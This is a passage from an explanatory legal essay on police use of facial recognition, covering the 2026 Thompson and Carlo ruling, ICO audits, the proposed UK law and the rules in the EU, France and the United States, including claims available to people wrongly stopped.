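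In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the list. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone. Thompson remembers the officers as harder to persuade. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* quotes him as saying his bank cards and passport "weren't enough".

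The software's error is understandable, since it mistook one brother for another. The officers' conduct is harder to excuse, because they doubted the match and then threatened to arrest the man. Checking his brother's record resolved the matter, and they could have done so before mentioning fingerprints.

The force paid Thompson a settlement, so no court ruled on whether officers had treated him lawfully. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, continued a separate challenge to the policy the force adopted in September 2024, after they first sued. The High Court dismissed that challenge on 21 April 2026.

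The main issue in the case was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The police may interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law". Their rules must be public, and clear enough for people to foresee roughly when the police will use the power. The rules also must not leave so much discretion that the use of the power depends entirely on the wishes of the officer in charge. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy failed this test because it let the police put cameras in almost any crowded place.

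The judges disagreed, mainly because the policy limits the reasons for using the cameras, the people on the watchlist and the locations. The force may use live facial recognition in only three situations:

- at or near a hotspot for crime or missing people
- to protect a major event or critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person will be at a particular place.

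A crime hotspot is a small area where the crime rate, or the increase in it, is in the top quarter for the local police command. A senior officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges* because the force's rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use facial recognition. Holgate and Farbey found no comparable gap in London's rules.

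Both sides mapped where the police could place cameras. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, first estimated 85% of London, then 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The force calculated that the parts of crime hotspots where it could physically set up cameras covered 7.6% of London. The judges did not need to choose between these figures, because a power can cover a large area and still have clear rules. The High Court's official summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), adds that many busy places are not hotspots and some quiet ones are.

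The ruling is convincing on that narrow issue, but its scope is limited. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges said they had heard no developed case on discrimination. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One concerns the watchlists, which held about 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024. The force seems to have used identical lists in different places, but the judges declined to rule on this because the claimants had not made it part of their case. Thompson said he would appeal.

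Under the same policy, the police could probably have scanned faces at the station in the constructed case. They may list someone who is wanted by a court, or whom they suspect of a serious crime, even if that person has no connection with the area. They would still need to show that the station was in or near a hotspot, or fitted one of the other two situations.

The policy is less helpful to the officers who stopped him, because under it an alert "on its own" should not be treated as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries. A breach of the force's own policy is evidence against the officers, but does not automatically make a stop unlawful.

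### The law in force and the August 2026 audits

Britain has no statute dedicated to police facial recognition. General laws on human rights, data protection, equality and police powers apply instead, together with each force's own policy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said that the technology "does not operate in a legal vacuum" and that its use must be lawful, fair and proportionate (ICO, 2025). But HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, found that the lack of a comprehensive statute makes it harder for forces to understand the legal basis for retrospective searches.

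In August 2026 the regulator, the ICO, published the results of five audits. *Facial recognition in policing* reports that, for live facial recognition, the police forces generally had a documented legal basis and collected no more data than they needed. They did less well on retrospective searches. The areas needing urgent attention included senior oversight, staff training, records of how forces use and share images, and checks for accuracy and bias.

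Police forces accepted 93 of the ICO's 107 recommendations in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police received the weaker rating of "limited" assurance for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

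A later audit of the Metropolitan Police found a similar pattern. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, the audit produced 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, including all three that the ICO marked urgent. The auditors could not confirm that investigators met deadlines for deleting the images they used in searches. The force still received a "reasonable" rating for both uses.

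These audits test whether a force manages personal data properly, not whether officers had good grounds to stop a particular person. A failed audit does not lead to compensation for anyone. A force could keep excellent records and still arrest people on weak matches, though poor records would make those arrests harder to challenge.

### The law and watchdog announced in November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the government announced a law on police facial recognition and a new independent watchdog. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system". The table compares the existing rules with the plan.

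| | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General laws and each force's policy | A specific law, as part of the Police Reform Bill |
| When police may use it | When necessary and proportionate | Also only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area |
| Oversight | Several bodies, including the ICO and the biometrics commissioner | One main watchdog, which could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology |
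| Bias | A general duty to consider equality | Rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race |
| Shops and other businesses | Data protection law | Also a separate legal code |

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said it lacked detail in key areas. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, how the code for businesses will be enforced, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, so none of the new safeguards were in force.

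His question about proportionality is the most important. A rule requiring only that wanted people "could be present" at a place would do little to restrict the police. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission found that London's watchlists averaged 15,537 names between September 2024 and May 2025, and someone on a list that long could be present in almost any busy street. The rule would restrict the police more if they had to give evidence about a particular person or explain why the people on the list were likely to visit that place.

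Twelve civil liberties groups had proposed much narrower limits in June. They wanted police to use live facial recognition only when lives are at risk, or to investigate serious crimes or find missing, kidnapped or trafficked people. They also wanted an independent body to authorise each deployment, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, takes the opposite view, warning that "clumsy regulations" could strangle the technology at birth, according to Clarke's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition*.

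The government's announcement does not mention compensation for people whom the police wrongly stop. An injunction could prevent further mistakes, but it would not compensate anyone the police have already wrongly stopped.

### Arrests, crime and the number of people scanned

Whether monitoring is proportionate depends partly on what it achieves. Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police attribute more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 to the technology, and that more than 1,400 of those arrested were charged or cautioned. The other third were not necessarily innocent, since some cases were probably still open and a person who had missed a court date might not need a new charge.

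The number of people scanned for each arrest varies greatly. The Croydon total comes from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the other figures come from Biometric Update. The last column is calculated by division.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
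| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, one year | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

Two of the four Suffolk arrests took place during a deployment in which the cameras raised no alerts, so they can't be credited to the technology. Excluding those two, the police scanned about 41,000 faces per arrest. Croydon's better figure may be due as much to the place and the watchlist as to the software.

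The Home Office also credits the Croydon cameras with safety benefits. The police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Crime can fall for many other reasons, so these figures would be more persuasive if compared with changes in similar areas without cameras. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* points out that the government keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that result from live facial recognition.

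At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching the conditions imposed on them. The other 79 may all have been correct matches, but they had apparently broken no rule that day, so accuracy alone doesn't settle who should be on a watchlist. Supporters could reasonably argue that checking on convicted sex offenders protects the public.

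Rowley's main evidence on accuracy is that cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The judgment also gives 12 false alerts for the period up to 10 October, and records that four of them led to no contact with the police. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* says 4.2 million faces were scanned in the year. Rowley may have used figures for only part of the year.

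False alerts were rare. The force raised its alert threshold in July 2024, after Thompson's stop, and none of its 453 alerts from 11 September to the end of that year was false. With a sample of that size, the underlying rate of false alerts could still have been as high as about 0.7%.

A system with a low rate of false alerts can still have other problems. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update, but stopped using live facial recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias. The force later revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume.

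Civil liberties groups mainly object that scanning everyone treats everyone as a suspect, an objection that better software would not answer. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live* (Collings, 2026) explains this view, held by eight organisations that asked the force in August 2026 to halt its plans. Carlo has also said that she stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because police were using the cameras there, and arrest figures cannot measure how many other people did the same.

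The police reply that their system immediately deletes the data of people it does not match. This reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove the objection, because the system has to measure each face before it can delete the data.

### What the passer-by could claim in England

English police have no general power to hold someone just to find out who he is. They may ask for his name, but he can usually decline and walk away. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, officers can arrest someone without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to suspect him of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary, for example because they can't otherwise find out his name. They can also detain him briefly for a search if they have reasonable grounds to suspect he is carrying stolen goods, a weapon or certain other items.

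Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, and an officer can base it on what a colleague tells him. A court might therefore accept that the operator's message gave the two officers grounds to suspect they had found the robber. The search is harder to defend than the officers' first question, because they did not arrest the passer-by, and a suspicion that he committed a robbery weeks ago is a poor reason to think he has stolen goods in his pocket today.

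His best claim would be for false imprisonment, because he would have to prove only that the police detained him. The force would then have to prove that it had a lawful reason. He would not need to show that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty. The chief officer is liable for wrongs that constables commit on duty, so he would not have to find the two officers or prove that they could afford the damages.

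Thompson's damages would be small. In 1997, in a different case with a claimant also called Thompson, the Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour of wrongful detention. Prices have at least doubled since then, so 25 minutes might be worth several hundred pounds, with more if the officers humiliated him. A solicitor could easily cost more than that. He could add a claim for distress under data protection law or for a breach of his human rights, but a human rights claim must normally be brought within a year.

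In this case, however, the officers released the man without telling him about the match. He would probably assume they had made an ordinary mistake, and would not know to ask for the two pictures and the similarity score before the force deleted them. Police could be required to give everyone stopped after an alert a short written notice, which would cost little. The notice could state that a computer match led to the stop and explain how to get the records and complain.

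A claim against the software supplier would be weaker. Someone who suffers only inconvenience and distress usually has no claim in negligence, and product liability law covers injury and damaged property, not lost time.

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a retrospective search and held him for hours, which gives him more to claim for. He is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police and from Hampshire Constabulary, which carried out the arrest. Biometric Update reports that Thames Valley Police acknowledged to him in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. That admission could help him, but the legal issue will still be whether officers had reasonable grounds to suspect him.

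### The European ban and its exceptions

The EU AI Act starts from a ban. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which covers live facial recognition. A force can't escape the ban by delaying the comparison for a few minutes. The Act allows three exceptions, and only where the use is strictly necessary:

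- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes on a list in the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and countries may adopt stricter rules. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if they don't get it. For every use, police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and they may use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for.

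The station operation would probably be unlawful in the EU. The Act's list of crimes includes organised or armed robbery, but not every robbery. Even if the wanted man had used a gun, the police would need a national law and a judge's approval for a search aimed at him. They could hardly justify adding thousands of other names to that search, as London's police do.

The Act also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the output of a real-time system. An arrest has such an effect, but a request for a name may not. The word "solely" weakens this ban, as it weakened Arizona's insurance law. If an operator glances at two photographs and agrees with the match, the police can claim that a human judgement supported the arrest. The two-person rule would help somewhat once it applies, but it has an exception for police.

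Retrospective searches face lighter rules, which start on 2 December 2027. Police using them to look for a suspect or a convicted person will need approval from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. Police will not need approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the crime, such as footage of the burglary. Choudhury's case began with that kind of search, so it would not have needed approval even in the EU. The Act will, however, prohibit police from making untargeted searches or basing adverse decisions solely on search results.

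Retrospective searches require the least independent approval, even though identity checks help least there, probably because legislators were more concerned about watching crowds than about false matches. A retrospective search affects fewer innocent people in the street, but someone it wrongly identifies may face a serious accusation with no easy way to disprove it.

The AI Act does not set up a compensation scheme for people stopped by mistake. They have to use national law on wrongful detention, or claim for unlawful use of their data under national rules based on the Law Enforcement Directive.

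### Monitoring without identification in France

The EU's ban does not cover software that looks for events without trying to identify people. France authorised a trial of such software in Law 2023-380 of 19 May 2023, passed to prepare for the Paris Olympics. Police and transport operators could use it at sports, entertainment and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence.

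A government decree limited the software to eight kinds of event, including an abandoned object, a weapon, a person on the ground, a fire and a dangerously dense crowd. The law prohibited facial recognition and any other biometric identification, and operators could not link the software automatically to other databases. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. A person had to look at the images and decide what to do.

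This design would have prevented the false match at the station, because there would have been no watchlist. The incident at Kenwood High School, where software mistook a packet of crisps for a gun, could still have happened, because officers can point a weapon at someone without knowing who he is.

In early 2025, an official evaluation committee reported that the software worked fairly well for detecting people entering restricted areas but poorly for abandoned objects. At one transport operator, only 21 of 270 alerts about objects proved relevant. Each false alert did little harm, since staff can deal with one about a suitcase by looking at the screen. But staff may stop looking carefully if they learn that more than nine in ten alerts are useless.

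La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, objected that software which classifies behaviour still constantly analyses everyone in view, and warned that a temporary Olympic measure would become permanent. The attempts to extend the trial give some support to that warning. The 2023 legal authority for the trial expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the trial in a transport security law, but the Constitutional Council struck down the clause in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the original bill, without ruling that the software itself was unconstitutional.

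The government tried again in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which proposed to run the trial until the end of 2027. The 2023 law no longer authorises any use of the software, so a French force that uses it now must rely on a newer provision.

### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause in the United States

The United States has no federal law dedicated to police facial recognition, although some states and cities restrict it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but courts have traditionally held that people have little privacy in what they show in public. A camera that scans faces in a street is therefore probably lawful unless a local law forbids it, so American courts pay more attention to what officers do after an alert than to the scan itself. The law may treat long-term tracking of someone's movements differently.

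To stop someone briefly, officers need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest he is involved in a crime. They can pat him down for weapons only if they reasonably suspect that he is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. A stop can turn into an arrest if officers use a lot of force or hold someone for too long.

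*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* applied these rules to an automated alert. One night in 2009, a number-plate reader on a police car misread a digit on Denise Green's plate and reported her Lexus as stolen. The photograph was too blurred to read. The officers in the camera car radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a GMC truck. A sergeant then followed Green and could have read her plate, but he assumed that the other officers had checked it.

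Several officers pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old woman with no criminal record. They made her kneel, handcuffed her and searched her and the car before someone noticed the wrong digit. A lower court ruled for the police without a trial, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2014. The parties appeared to agree that an unconfirmed alert alone did not provide reasonable suspicion. The appeal judges held that a jury should decide whether the sergeant had reasonably relied on his colleagues. A jury could also find that the officers had arrested Green without probable cause and used excessive force.

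The dispatcher's check failed to catch the computer's mistake because she confirmed only that the number was on the list, not that it was on Green's car. Anyone who compared "GMC truck" with the Lexus in front of them would have seen the problem.

Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit led to more detailed rules for facial recognition. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to require police to have independent evidence before arresting anyone identified by a facial recognition result or by a photographic line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases back to 2017 in which officers had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

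The Detroit rules are better than the European ban on decisions based "solely" on a match because they also limit police reliance on weak confirmation. If the software matches a lookalike, a witness picking that person out of a line-up is no longer enough for an arrest. But the rules come from a settlement, which binds only the parties, so police in other cities can still make such arrests.

If officers had stopped the passer-by at an American station, the match and the operator's comparison might have justified a few questions. They would have needed reason to think he was armed before patting him down, and stronger evidence to search his bag. An arrest would not have been unlawful merely because he was the wrong man. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of the wrong person because the police had probable cause to arrest one man and reasonably mistook another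 for him.

### Claims against American police and vendors

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue local officers who violate their constitutional rights. Officers can often avoid paying damages through qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. This usually means that earlier court decisions had made clear that similar conduct was unlawful. In *Green*, the appeal judges refused to grant the sergeant immunity before trial because the law was already clear on the facts as Green described them.

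Defenders of immunity argue that officers have to make quick decisions and should not face financial ruin over an unsettled point of law. That argument is reasonable when officers are responding to a weapon alert, but weak when they make an arrest after weeks of investigation. Immunity also causes a problem with new technology. The first person harmed by a new type of alert may lose because no court has ruled on that type of alert. If the judge grants immunity without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, the second person may lose for the same reason.

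Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for their officers' violations. The claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom, or a serious failure to train its officers, caused the violation. A written instruction to stop every car that a plate reader flags would be good evidence. If the policy requires officers to verify each alert and they routinely fail to, the claimant has to prove that practice, which is difficult when the department keeps poor records.

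Claims against vendors are even harder. Section 1983 generally covers private companies only when they act together with the state or do its work, and selling software to a police department is usually not enough. Under ordinary state law, the vendor can argue that it only supplied a lead and that the officers' decision caused the arrest. Vendors often state in their contracts and training materials that a match is not grounds for an arrest. The person arrested never signed the contract and may not be able to see the software's test results.

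Even a strong privacy law may not cover monitoring done for the government. Illinois lets people sue private companies that collect their biometric data without consent, but the statute exempts contractors when they work for state or local government. A person could therefore have a claim if a vendor's face recognition system scanned them for a store, but not if the same vendor scanned them for the police.

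The vendor's defence is fair if the vendor disclosed the error rate honestly and the officers ignored it, but much less fair if the vendor advertised near-perfect accuracy and designed a screen that encouraged quick confirmation. In that case, the requirement for human review protects the vendor from lawsuits even if the review does not protect the public.

Police departments can change this more easily than the people they stop can, because they can refuse to buy the software. A city could require the vendor to publish independent test results, keep a log of every alert, and pay part of any damages when a software fault contributed to a wrongful arrest.
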